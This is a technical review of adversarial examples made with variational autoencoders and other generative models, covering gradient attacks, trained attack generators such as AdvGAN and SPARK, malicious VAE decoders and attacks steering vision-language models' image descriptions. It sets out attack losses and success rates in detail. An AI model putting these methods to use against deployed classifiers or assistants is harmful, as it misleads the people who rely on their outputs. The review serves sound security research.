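# Adversarial examples made with variational autoencoders and other generative models, and how far they can be detected

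## Classifiers, adversarial examples and variational autoencoders

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or made so that a machine learning classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. In the best-known illustration, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added a pattern too faint to notice to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the result a gibbon. Attackers usually compute a new pattern for each picture. They can also use a generative model, which produces new data resembling its training data. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is an early and still common example. An attacker can train a generative model, or search through its possible outputs, until it yields images that look ordinary but that the target classifier mislabels. A defender has to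 catch those images before acting on the classifier's answer. Most of the evidence on both attacks and defences comes from image classifiers.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the input x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through layers and ends with one score per class. These scores are called logits, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) write them as Z(x) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax keeps the order, so the classifier returns the class with the largest logit.

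The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which their logits are equal and no other class has a higher one. An attack either moves an input across such a boundary without changing what a person sees in it, or creates a new input that lies on the wrong side.

### The definition and the budget

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, give the usual formal definition. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier assigns to a clean input x. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

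f(x′) ≠ f(x), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The formula doesn't include human judgment, so the budget serves as a proxy for it. If ε is small enough, a viewer still sees the same object, so if the classifier labeled x correctly, a different label for x′ must be wrong. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to produce any wrong label, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a specific one chosen in advance.

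The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm measures human perception perfectly, and some of the attacks made with generative models set no limit on the size of the change. These attacks produce unrestricted adversarial examples, which only have to look natural and keep their true label.

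### How many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier with four input pixels shows where the vulnerability comes from. It computes the score s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ and assigns label A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.2, so its label is A. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.03 reduces the score most by lowering every pixel with a positive weight and raising every pixel with a negative one by the full 0.03, which gives (0.57, 0.43, 0.47, 0.53). The score drops by 4 × 0.03 = 0.12, to 0.08, so the label is still A.

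With 784 pixels and weights of the same size, the same change of 0.03 per pixel moves the score by 784 × 0.03, or about 23.5. An image that scored 10 would then score about −13.5. Random noise of equal strength moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change, the score typically moves by about 0.03 × √784 = 0.84.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a change to the input can move the score by ε·m·n while its L∞ size stays at ε, however large n becomes. They tested this on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25.

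They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly around any given input. This is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Carlini and Wagner, however, measured the target class's logit along the line from the clean image to the adversarial one, for 1,000 test images in each of two datasets, and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because a function with many small bends may still be nearly straight overall. The strict version of the linear theory therefore looks wrong, but its account of how many small input changes add up to a large change in output is still roughly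 right.

### Attacks on one input at a time

The fast gradient sign method applies the linear recipe to a neural network. It computes how the classifier's loss (its training error on the true label y) would change with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and takes one step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this single step with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It raised a shallow classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a deeper one's to 89.4%.

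Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and reached nearly the same loss every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

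The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works instead of fixing the budget beforehand. In its L2 form it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The second term keeps falling until the logit of the target class t exceeds every other logit by κ, so a larger κ produces more confident mistakes. A search over the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

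This optimization has to be repeated for each new image. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 steps per image. An attack generator is a network that is trained once and then applied to any input in a single pass, so it avoids repeating the optimization.

### Access and transfer

Computing the gradient in these formulas requires the victim classifier's parameters. An attacker who has them works in the white-box setting. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines the black-box setting as one where the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. In that setting, attackers commonly train a surrogate classifier, which Wang and colleagues call a shadow model, to approximate the victim. They then use the surrogate's gradients to make adversarial examples and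 submit these to the victim.

An attack built on a substitute model can work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input made to mislead one model often misleads another. Transfer attacks usually succeed less often than attacks made directly on the target. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, a network had an error rate of 89.4% on adversarial examples made from its own gradients and 40.9% on examples made against a differently trained network. Mądry and colleagues found the same gap in networks trained on adversarial examples to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their best network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. These results, from 2014 and 2017, show the direction of the effect on small images, but the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models.

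### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that code. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) added a random step between the two networks.

Given an image x, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each entry of a latent code z. The model then samples each entry as zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼηⱼ, where ηⱼ is noise drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Because the noise does not depend on μ or σ, the training procedure can still compute how a small change in either would affect the result. The decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂.

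Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over the training images:

‖x − x̂‖² / (2s²) + ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the constant s sets its weight. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal. A code entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the divergence, but it also carries no information about x. Moving its mean to 2 adds 2, while keeping the mean at 0 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds about 1.8.

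The two terms conflict. With reconstruction error alone, the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere, and a code picked from the gaps between them might decode to nonsense. If the KL term fell to zero, every image would have the same distribution of codes, so a code would give the decoder no information about which image it came from. A well-trained VAE balances the two terms, packing its codes closely enough around the origin that a random draw from the standard normal decodes to a plausible image. This property gives an attacker a reason to search the space of codes.

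Minimising the sum also maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to its training data. Defenders have tried to use such probabilities to flag odd inputs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the gap between the bound and the true log-probability equals the encoder's error in inferring which codes could have produced x. A VAE's estimate of how likely an image is therefore tends to be too low.

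VAE reconstructions tend to be blurred because of the squared error used in training. Several different images can lead to the same code, and the output with the smallest average squared distance from all of them is their mean. If two portraits share a code and differ only in where the hairline runs, the decoder minimizes the error by producing a grey smear between the two positions. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) adds that natural images carry most of their power in coarse, slowly varying structure, so fine detail contributes little to the error. The blur is a handicap for an attacker because a reconstruction already differs from its original before any adversarial change is made, and that difference uses up part of any perturbation budget.

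Other generative models avoid much of this blur or work on different principles. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The VAE-GAN is a hybrid that applies a discriminator to a VAE's reconstructions. A normalizing flow transforms noise into data through a chain of invertible steps, so it can compute the exact probability of any input. A diffusion model adds noise to training images step by step and trains a network to remove it, so that the network can then generate images from pure noise. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion still use a VAE. They run the diffusion process on the VAE's codes, and its decoder produces the final image.

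### Attacks on a VAE and attacks made with one

Two lines of research have similar names but attack different models. In an attack on a VAE, the attacker changes the input, but not the VAE's weights, so that the VAE reconstructs something else. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a hypothetical case in which two people save bandwidth by sending each other only latent codes. The attacker gives the sender a picture that looks like a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into a different image, perhaps a request for money.

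Kos and colleagues tried three ways of finding the disturbance: attacking a classifier attached to the codes, matching the decoded output to a target image, and matching the code itself to the target's code. On MNIST, the first attack fooled the classifier every time, but many of the reconstructions failed to turn into the target digit. Matching the codes worked better. On photographs of house numbers, it turned about 85 of 100 reconstructions into convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 for matching the outputs.

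In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) found that no attack they tested on digits, house numbers and faces rebuilt the target well without visibly distorting the input. Their conclusion differs from that of Kos and colleagues partly because the two groups judged success differently. Kos and colleagues mainly checked whether the output belonged to the target class, whereas Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues wanted it to resemble one particular target image. Kos and colleagues also noted that, in a sample of twelve altered house numbers, two already looked like zeros before the VAE had processed them. Attacking a VAE this way seems possible but noticeably harder than attacking a classifier, where the disturbance can be invisible. Researchers have nevertheless continued to work on the threat. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust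 Latent Encoding* (2025) retrained the encoder of Stable Diffusion's VAE on inputs disturbed by projected gradient descent, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, to make its codes more stable.

In an attack made with a VAE, the attacker uses the VAE to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) extends this beyond images, using a VAE's decoder to generate a perturbation that is added to a recording of brain signals. An attacker can train a generative model as an attack generator that perturbs any input, retrain a VAE's decoder into a malicious decoder whose reconstructions the classifier gets wrong, or leave the model's weights unchanged and search its latent codes for an output that misleads the classifier. The choice affects what a defender can inspect. In Kos and colleagues' attack on a VAE, the input image carries the perturbation, whereas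 with a malicious decoder the input image can be clean because the fault is in the decoder's weights.

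## Networks trained to produce adversarial examples

A gradient attack starts afresh on each image, without reusing the information about the classifier that it computed for earlier ones. An attack generator stores this information in its weights, so the attacker has to obtain it only once, during training. Researchers call this amortisation.

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, compared the idea to artistic style transfer. Early style-transfer programs ran gradient descent on a photograph's pixels to give it the style of another picture. Later ones used a network trained in advance to produce roughly the same result in one pass.

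### The loss and one training step

Let f be the victim classifier, g the generator and x a training image. Baluja and Fischer choose the generator's weights to minimise, over all training images, the sum

β · D(g(x), x) + L(f(g(x)), f(x)).

D measures how far the altered image is from the original, using the L2 distance. L measures how far the classifier's output on the altered image is from the output the attacker wants, which the attacker works out from f(x). Without L, the generator would learn to copy its input. A high value of the weight β gives faithful images that often fail to mislead the classifier, and a low value gives less faithful images that mislead it more often. β penalizes change but doesn't cap the change to any one image, so it isn't a perturbation budget.

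Suppose the attacker wants to train a generator to alter images of digits so that the classifier labels every one as a 7. In one training step, the attacker passes an image of a 3 through the classifier, records the output probabilities and modifies them to make a target in which 7 is the most probable digit. The generator then produces an altered 3, which the attacker also passes through the classifier. The loss compares the altered image with the original and the new probabilities with the target. Backpropagation carries the error through the classifier and the altered image to the generator, and only the generator's weights are updated. Training doesn't use the true labels, so the images can be unlabelled. The attacker needs the classifier's gradients throughout training but doesn't need access to the classifier afterwards.

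To make a classifier read a 3 as a 7, the simplest target output would give the 7 a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Baluja and Fischer instead rerank the classifier's original output. They set the target class to α times the current highest probability, leave the other entries unchanged and rescale the list so that it sums to 1. For example, suppose α = 1.5, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack targets the last class. The 0.1 becomes 1.05, and dividing by the new total of 1.95 gives about 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. The true class, which started at 0.7, now ranks second. A generator can reach this target with a smaller change to the image than it would need to remove every trace of the 3.

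### Perturbing the image or redrawing it

Baluja and Fischer built their networks in two forms. A perturbation network computes a change G(x) and adds it to the input. Its output is g(x) = tanh(x + G(x)), where tanh keeps each pixel value between −1 and 1. An adversarial autoencoder generates the whole image anew, much as a VAE does but without the random codes, and the distance term is its reconstruction error.

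The MNIST experiments used autoencoders of three designs, with a separate network trained for each target digit. Lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the average success rate from 62–69%, depending on the design, to 89–96%, but made the images look less like the originals. At the highest β, no attack turned a 0 into a 1. Reranking was meant to keep the original class in second place, and it did so in more than nine out of ten successful attacks.

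One of their side experiments shows how a success count can mislead. They ran 1,000 digits through all ten networks in sequence, with each network altering the previous one's output. Every network obtained its target label for 741 digits. When each network started from the clean image instead, all ten succeeded on only 283 digits. But the repeated changes degraded the digits, which were usually unrecognisable by the ninth network. An image that no person can read has no true label, so it isn't an adversarial example, even though it still counts as a success.

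For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attacked classifier was Inception ResNet v2, which misclassified 19.9% of clean validation images. The autoencoders made it assign the chosen label to between 57% and 92% of 1,000 test images, depending on the design and the target class. The perturbation networks succeeded on 43% to 86% of images when the target class was binoculars, soccer ball or zebra, but on at most 0.2% when it was volcano, even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on volcanoes.

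The autoencoders blurred fine detail, as VAEs do, and this partly helped the attacker. A network that can't redraw an edge exactly is penalised for the error anyway, so adversarial changes in the same place add little to the penalty. In a photograph of a dog, many of the networks barely changed the sky but altered the outline of the face. The success rates can't be compared directly with those of attacks held to a fixed budget, because β allows large changes to some images.

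Adversarial examples from these generators transferred poorly to other classifiers. One generator fooled the classifier it was trained against on 82.5% of digits, but fooled a classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights on only 15.7%, and three classifiers with other architectures on between 8% and 29%. Training a generator against three classifiers at once raised its success rate to 35% and 64% on the two classifiers left out of training. A generator evidently learns the peculiarities of the classifiers it is trained against, and much of the later work tries to prevent this.

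### One perturbation for every input

The perturbation networks on ImageNet also learned to mostly ignore their input and add nearly the same pattern to every picture. For example, the network whose target class was soccer ball added a faint piece of a ball to the lower left corner. A universal perturbation is a pattern that misleads a classifier when added to almost any image, and other researchers set out to train networks to find one.

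*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), by Poursaeed and colleagues, uses one framework for both per-image and universal perturbations. For a per-image perturbation, the network receives the image. For a universal one, it receives a fixed random pattern, as *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains, so its output is the same for every image. Training adjusts that output until it works across the whole set of images. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), by Hayes and Danezis, takes a similar approach but adds the size of the perturbation to the loss, whereas Poursaeed and colleagues rescale the perturbation before adding it to the image.

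A universal perturbation is the extreme case of amortisation, because the attacker reuses one pattern on every image. Once they have the pattern, they no longer need the network that produced it, and each further attack takes only one addition per pixel. A per-image generator takes milliseconds for each image but can fit its changes to that image.

### AdvGAN

The L2 distance is a poor guide to what people notice. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, therefore added a discriminator. Their system, AdvGAN, trains a generator G that outputs a perturbation, a discriminator that tries to tell perturbed images from real ones, and a loss with three parts:

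L_adv + λ₁ · L_GAN + λ₂ · max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c).

L_adv falls as the victim classifier's output moves towards the attacker's chosen class. L_GAN falls as the discriminator becomes less able to detect the perturbed images. The last term is zero until the size of the perturbation exceeds c, then grows in proportion to the excess.

On MNIST, with no pixel changing by more than 0.3, the attack trained with the full loss succeeded on 98.3% of images. The figure was 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a loss resembling that of Baluja and Fischer. The discriminator places an extra demand on the generator, so it is a little surprising that it made the attack stronger. Xiao and colleagues suggest that images closer to real ones mislead better, though steadier training could also explain the result. They also attacked Inception v3 with 100 photographs, changing no pixel by more than 0.01,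 and every attack worked. When 50 people were shown pairs of original and altered photographs, they chose the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

To attack a classifier they couldn't inspect, Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to copy its outputs. With a surrogate trained once on clean images, attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks succeeded only 10% and 13% of the time. They then alternated between improving the generator and querying the target for labels on the generator's latest images, so that the surrogate learned how the target responds to adversarial inputs. Success rates rose to 79% and 82%, but this required repeated queries to the target during training.

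AdvGAN did much worse against defended classifiers. Networks trained on adversarial examples misclassified between 6% and 19% of its MNIST images and between 14% and 29% of its CIFAR-10 images. These rates are low, though higher than those of the fast gradient sign method and an optimisation attack in 14 of 15 comparisons. The paper's headline result, 92.76% on a public MNIST challenge, is the accuracy that the defended classifier kept under attack, not the attack's success rate. Xiao and colleagues trained some of the defended networks by the iterative method of Mądry and colleagues, which Wiyatno and colleagues overlook when they object that the defences had trained only on examples from the fast gradient sign method. A stronger reservation is that all the attacks in the comparison targeted undefended models, so none was adaptive.

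### Generators trained for transfer

Later methods changed the generator's training data or its loss. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trains the generator on a data set unrelated to the victim's, such as paintings or cartoons, with a loss that scores the surrogate's output on the perturbed image relative to its output on the clean one. Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP) uses the surrogate's internal features instead of its final output, and trains the generator to push apart the features of the clean and perturbed images. Different classifiers presumably share more of these features than of their exact decision boundaries. *NAT* (2025) trains each generator to target a single neuron. In its tests across data sets, the attacker tries 40 such generators against each victim.

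Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many of these attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. They measured the share of images misclassified by ResNet-50, seven other ordinary classifiers and five defences. LTP averaged 75.1% and the cross-domain method 69.6%, while a standard per-image attack, the fast gradient sign method with ten steps and momentum, averaged 38.3%. A decade of work has therefore largely overcome the poor transfer that Baluja and Fischer reported, at least between similar architectures. LTP succeeded on over 98% of images against three other convolutional networks but on 53.5% against ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. GE-AdvGAN, a descendant of AdvGAN, succeeded on 18.1% against ViT.

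Per-image attacks have also improved. One that first fine-tunes its surrogate averaged a success rate of 86.4%, higher than any generator in the benchmark. The adversarially trained classifier mislabelled about 40% of the images from almost every attack, including the weakest. The benchmark counts any wrong label as a success, so much of that 40% is probably the classifier's ordinary error rate. Against a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model, LTP succeeded on 26% of images. The benchmark puts attacks built on diffusion models in the same category as the generators, but they generally still optimise each image.

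### AnyAttack and its successors

Vision-language models take an image and a text and answer in words, so an attacker can aim for a whole false description instead of a false label. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator for this purpose on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. The method uses CLIP, which maps images and texts to vectors so that an image lies close to its caption. CLIP's frozen image encoder E turns a target image x into a vector of 512 numbers, and a trained decoder turns that vector into a perturbation δ whose L∞ norm is at most 16/255. The attacker adds δ to an unrelated image r. Training pushes E(r + δ) towards E(x) and away from the vectors of the other images in the batch, so the encoder gives the altered image a vector close to the target's, although a person still sees r. Training needs no labels because the target image provides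 the supervision.

Because the decoder never receives r, AnyAttack produces a universal perturbation for each target, which the attacker can add to any picture. Pretraining took 520,000 steps on three A100 graphics processors, each handling 600 images per step, for a total of about 940 million image presentations. Shorter fine-tuning for each task followed.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models matched the altered images with the targets' descriptions. On a classification task with image and text pairs, their best version reached 44.8%, compared with 24.8% for the strongest competing method. They also tested 100 targets on two commercial models of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the target's description as relevant to the altered image in 31% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 38%, compared with 5% and 28% for the best competing methods. This test was lenient because "partially relevant"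 counted as success.

*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested AnyAttack more strictly and found that it succeeded in only 0.4% of cases. Six newer open models captioned the altered image and the target image, and another language model judged whether the two captions meant the same. Because the victim models, the images and the criterion for success had all changed, the earlier figures may still be right for what they measured, but they are weak evidence that the attack can control how a current model describes an image.

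Shahgir and colleagues' own generator, SPARK, receives both the target and the image it has to alter. It refines its perturbation in a loop, four times in the standard version, with the same small network at every pass:

h ← h + G(image, target, tanh(h), k), with δ = ε · tanh(h).

Here k is the pass number and h is an unbounded working version of the perturbation. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, δ can't exceed the budget ε. During training, three frozen image encoders stand in for the unknown victim models.

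SPARK succeeded in 53.4% of cases on the same test as AnyAttack, compared with 61.6% for PRAFAttack, a leading per-image method that uses 300 gradient steps. The gap widened on unfamiliar photographs from a separate set, ObjectNet, where SPARK fell to 19.9% and PRAFAttack to 43.0%. Overfitting also appeared in the design tests. A version of SPARK with separate weights for each of the four passes had four times as many parameters and a lower training loss, but it transferred less well, at 50.8%.

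Shahgir and colleagues found that the generator was more useful as a starting point for PRAFAttack, which optimises each image separately. When PRAFAttack started from SPARK's output instead of random noise, it needed only 50 steps to reach 63.4% success, and it reached 69.0% after 300. With a stronger set of five encoders, starting from SPARK's output also raised PRAFAttack's success against three of the newest commercial models, from 31.9% to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.1% to 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5 and from 45.5% to 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon. These gains are modest, and most of the attack's success comes from the per-image optimisation that generators were meant to replace.

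### When a trained attack is cheaper

Claims that generators are fast usually leave out training time. Xiao and colleagues report that producing 1,000 adversarial images takes less than 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN, 0.06 seconds with the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours with an optimisation attack. At those speeds, AdvGAN would make up for an hour of training within about 330 images compared with the optimisation attack, but only after at least 60 million compared with the fast gradient sign method.

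In general, a generator that costs T to train and g per image breaks even with an attack costing p per image after

N = T / (p − g)

images. The training run of Baluja and Fischer on ImageNet makes a convenient example. It had 6,400 steps of 20 images, so 128,000 images in all. Take one forward pass through the classifier as the unit of cost, and suppose that the generator is as large as the classifier. By the accounting that Shahgir and colleagues use, a backward pass costs about one unit through a frozen network and two through a network in training. Each training image then needs one unit to score the original, two for the passes through the classifier with the altered image, and three for the generator, which makes six. The total T is 768,000 units and g is 1. A gradient attack costs two units per step.

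| Per-image attack | Cost per image (p) | Break-even (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 | 768,000 images |
| 10 steps | 20 | about 40,000 images |
| 300 steps | 600 | about 1,300 images |
| 200,000 steps | 400,000 | 2 images |

The bottom row is an extreme case, based on the 200,000 steps per image in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of loss functions. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Baluja and Fischer's networks are targeted, so about 1,300 images is the fairest estimate. That figure is for one target class, and an attacker who wants to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 1,000 such networks. The estimate also leaves out the search for good training settings and assumes that both attacks work equally well.

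Larger systems must process far more images before they save as much computation as their training used. Training SPARK took 13.1 million trillion arithmetic operations. Shahgir and colleagues calculate that it would save that much after about 22,000 images if used as a warm start that cuts the five-encoder attack from 300 steps to 100. If it replaced the less compute-intensive three-encoder attack, which uses 57 trillion operations per image against SPARK's 0.37 trillion, it would need about 231,000 images and would still succeed less often.

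An attacker who uses a network that somebody else has trained avoids the computation of training one. *VisInject* (2026) uses AnyAttack's published weights unchanged and describes attacking each further photograph as "essentially free", though the perturbation can only imitate a target image and can't carry a chosen phrase. The time needed for each image may also matter more than the total computation. An attacker who alters inputs as they pass through a running system, as with a malicious decoder, can train for days beforehand but has only moments for each image.

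A generator may need retraining for a new victim model or perturbation budget. Shahgir and colleagues took a generator trained for a budget of 16/255 and shrank its perturbations to 8/255, after which it succeeded in at most 5.3% of cases. A generator trained for 8/255 from the start reached 22.1%, close to PRAFAttack's 22.5%.

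## Turning a variational autoencoder's decoder into an attack

An attack generator is an extra component that the attacker has to insert between the input and the classifier. Some systems already have a VAE there, which reconstructs every input before the classifier receives it. Engineers use these VAEs to remove noise, detect anomalies or compress readings from a network of sensors. In 2019, Wang and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could keep the VAE's encoder and retrain only its decoder, so that the reconstructions still look right to a person but the classifier mislabels them. They called such a decoder a malicious variational decoder.

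An attacker can also supply both the encoder and the decoder of the VAE. Together they form an attack generator that reconstructs the whole image with adversarial changes, as Baluja and Fischer's autoencoders do, whereas AdvGAN adds a perturbation to the original image. A decoder can also generate new images from random codes. Wang and colleagues mention making adversarial examples this way, but all their experiments start from real images.

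### Two stages of training

The attacker begins by training an ordinary VAE, with the usual reconstruction and KL terms. The attacker then freezes the encoder e and continues to train the decoder g, now minimising

c · L_adv + ‖g(e(x)) − x‖₂

over the training images x. Like Baluja and Fischer's loss, this balances misleading the classifier against staying close to the original. The constant c multiplies the adversarial loss L_adv, whereas their β multiplies the distance, so raising c has the same effect as lowering β. Wang and colleagues tried five values between 0.003 and 1 and settled on 0.01 for MNIST and 0.003 for CIFAR-10. As with β, nothing caps the change to any one image, even though they start from a definition with a perturbation budget.

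Because the training has two stages, an attacker can switch to a different target class quickly by returning to the ordinary VAE and repeating only the adversarial stage. Each target still needs its own decoder.

The adversarial loss is the logit margin from the Carlini–Wagner attack:

L_adv = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ , −κ ).

Z stands for the logits that the classifier gives the decoded image, and t is the target class. Suppose there are three classes, the attacker wants the third, and the logits are 5, 2 and 1. The highest competing logit is 5, so the loss is 5 − 1 = 4. After some training, the logits are 3, 2 and 3.5. The classifier now returns the target class, and the margin is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5.

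With κ = 0, the adversarial term is already at its minimum of 0, so only the distance term still affects this image. With κ = 2, the adversarial term is −0.5 and can keep falling until the target's logit leads by 2, for example at logits of 2, 1 and 4. The classifier then gives the target class e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of the runner-up.

Wang and colleagues used κ = 0 in their main experiments, which tends to leave images just across the decision boundary. That is enough to fool the classifier used in training, but another classifier's boundary may lie slightly further away. When they tried values of κ from 1 to 40, success against a classifier they couldn't inspect rose slightly.

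### Decoding another encoder's codes

A decoder learns to reconstruct inputs from one encoder's codes, and an attacker may not have the victim's encoder. Wang and colleagues argue that the decoder can still work because the KL term pulls every VAE's codes towards the same standard normal distribution. But the decoder would be fully independent of the encoder only if the KL term fell to zero. It then couldn't reconstruct anything, because it relies on how the encoder's output departs from the standard normal.

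Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker must estimate the mean and variance of the victim encoder's codes, but this alone wouldn't be enough. For example, an encoder might give a certain handwritten 3 the code (1.2, −0.5), while a copy that reverses the sign of every entry gives it (−1.2, 0.5), which the original decoder might draw as a 7. If the original codes follow a standard normal distribution overall, so do the reversed ones, and the two sets have the same mean and variance. VAEs trained separately can differ by a reversal like this, or by any rotation of the codes, because a standard normal distribution is the same in every direction.

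The attacker therefore needs to know which code belongs to which image. In the procedure that Wang and colleagues actually use, the attacker gets these pairs by passing images through the victim's encoder and recording the code for each one, then trains the decoder to rebuild the images from these codes. Wang and colleagues call this step calibration, and adversarial training follows it.

They also varied the share of the data used for calibration from 10% to 100%. On MNIST, this made no significant difference to the success rate or the distortion. On CIFAR-10, more data reduced the distortion. Ten percent of the MNIST training set is still 6,000 images, and they didn't test an uncalibrated decoder, so the results don't show that an attacker could succeed with only a few pairs.

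The success rate is also a poor measure of calibration. A badly calibrated decoder might turn a 3 into a clear 7. The classifier's answer of 7 would then count as a successful attack, even though a person would also read the image as a 7.

### Four levels of access

Wang and colleagues define four settings, depending on whether the attacker has the classifier's parameters and whether the attacker has the encoder's. In every setting, the attacker has images similar to the classifier's training data and knows the length of the codes. When the attacker doesn't have the classifier's parameters, they use a surrogate classifier.

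The rules for a hidden encoder are inconsistent. The definition of the double-black-box setting bars the attacker from querying the victim's encoder to estimate its codes, so the attacker has to train a surrogate encoder instead. But Wang and colleagues prescribe calibration for both settings with a hidden encoder, and calibration queries the victim's encoder. "Hidden" is best understood to mean that the attacker can't see the encoder's parameters but can collect its codes.

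They tested the attack on 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Their classifiers were more than 95% accurate on MNIST and more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. In each setting they trained ten decoders, one for each target class. The table gives the average success rate across the ten targets, with the rates for the worst and best targets in brackets.

| Setting | Classifier | Encoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
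|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-white-box | known | known | 97.6% (96.1–99.2) | 99.6% (99.0–100) |
| Black-box-encoder | known | hidden | 97.9% (95.7–99.3) | 99.7% (98.7–100) |
| Black-box-classifier | hidden | known | 38.2% (17.8–61.5) | 58.6% (31.1–90.0) |
| Double-black-box | hidden | hidden | 37.6% (15.7–56.4) | 58.1% (24.8–90.0) |

Hiding the encoder from the attacker had almost no effect on the average success rate, while hiding the classifier cut it by about three fifths on MNIST and two fifths on CIFAR-10. The paper's abstract gives a success rate "above 95%" on both data sets without specifying the setting. For targeted attacks, this is true only if the attacker has the victim classifier's parameters.

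Even the lower figures may overstate how well the attack transfers. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate and the victim had the same six convolutional layers and differed only near the output, where one had a layer of 512 units and the other had a layer of 200. On MNIST, the surrogate had four convolutional layers and the victim had two. The closer match on CIFAR-10 could explain why the attack transferred better there, and an attacker who guessed the victim's architecture less well would probably do worse than 58%.

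The known and hidden encoders also had similar designs. For MNIST, each had a single hidden layer, with 512 units in one and 600 in the other, and both produced codes of ten numbers. The results show that calibration can compensate for that difference, but they don't cover a victim encoder of a different design.

Wang and colleagues also don't mention excluding images that already belonged to the target class. These would make up about a tenth of a random sample, and each could count as a success without any attack. If they were included, they could account for most of the 15.7% success rate on the hardest MNIST target.

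### Distortion, speed and the choice of images

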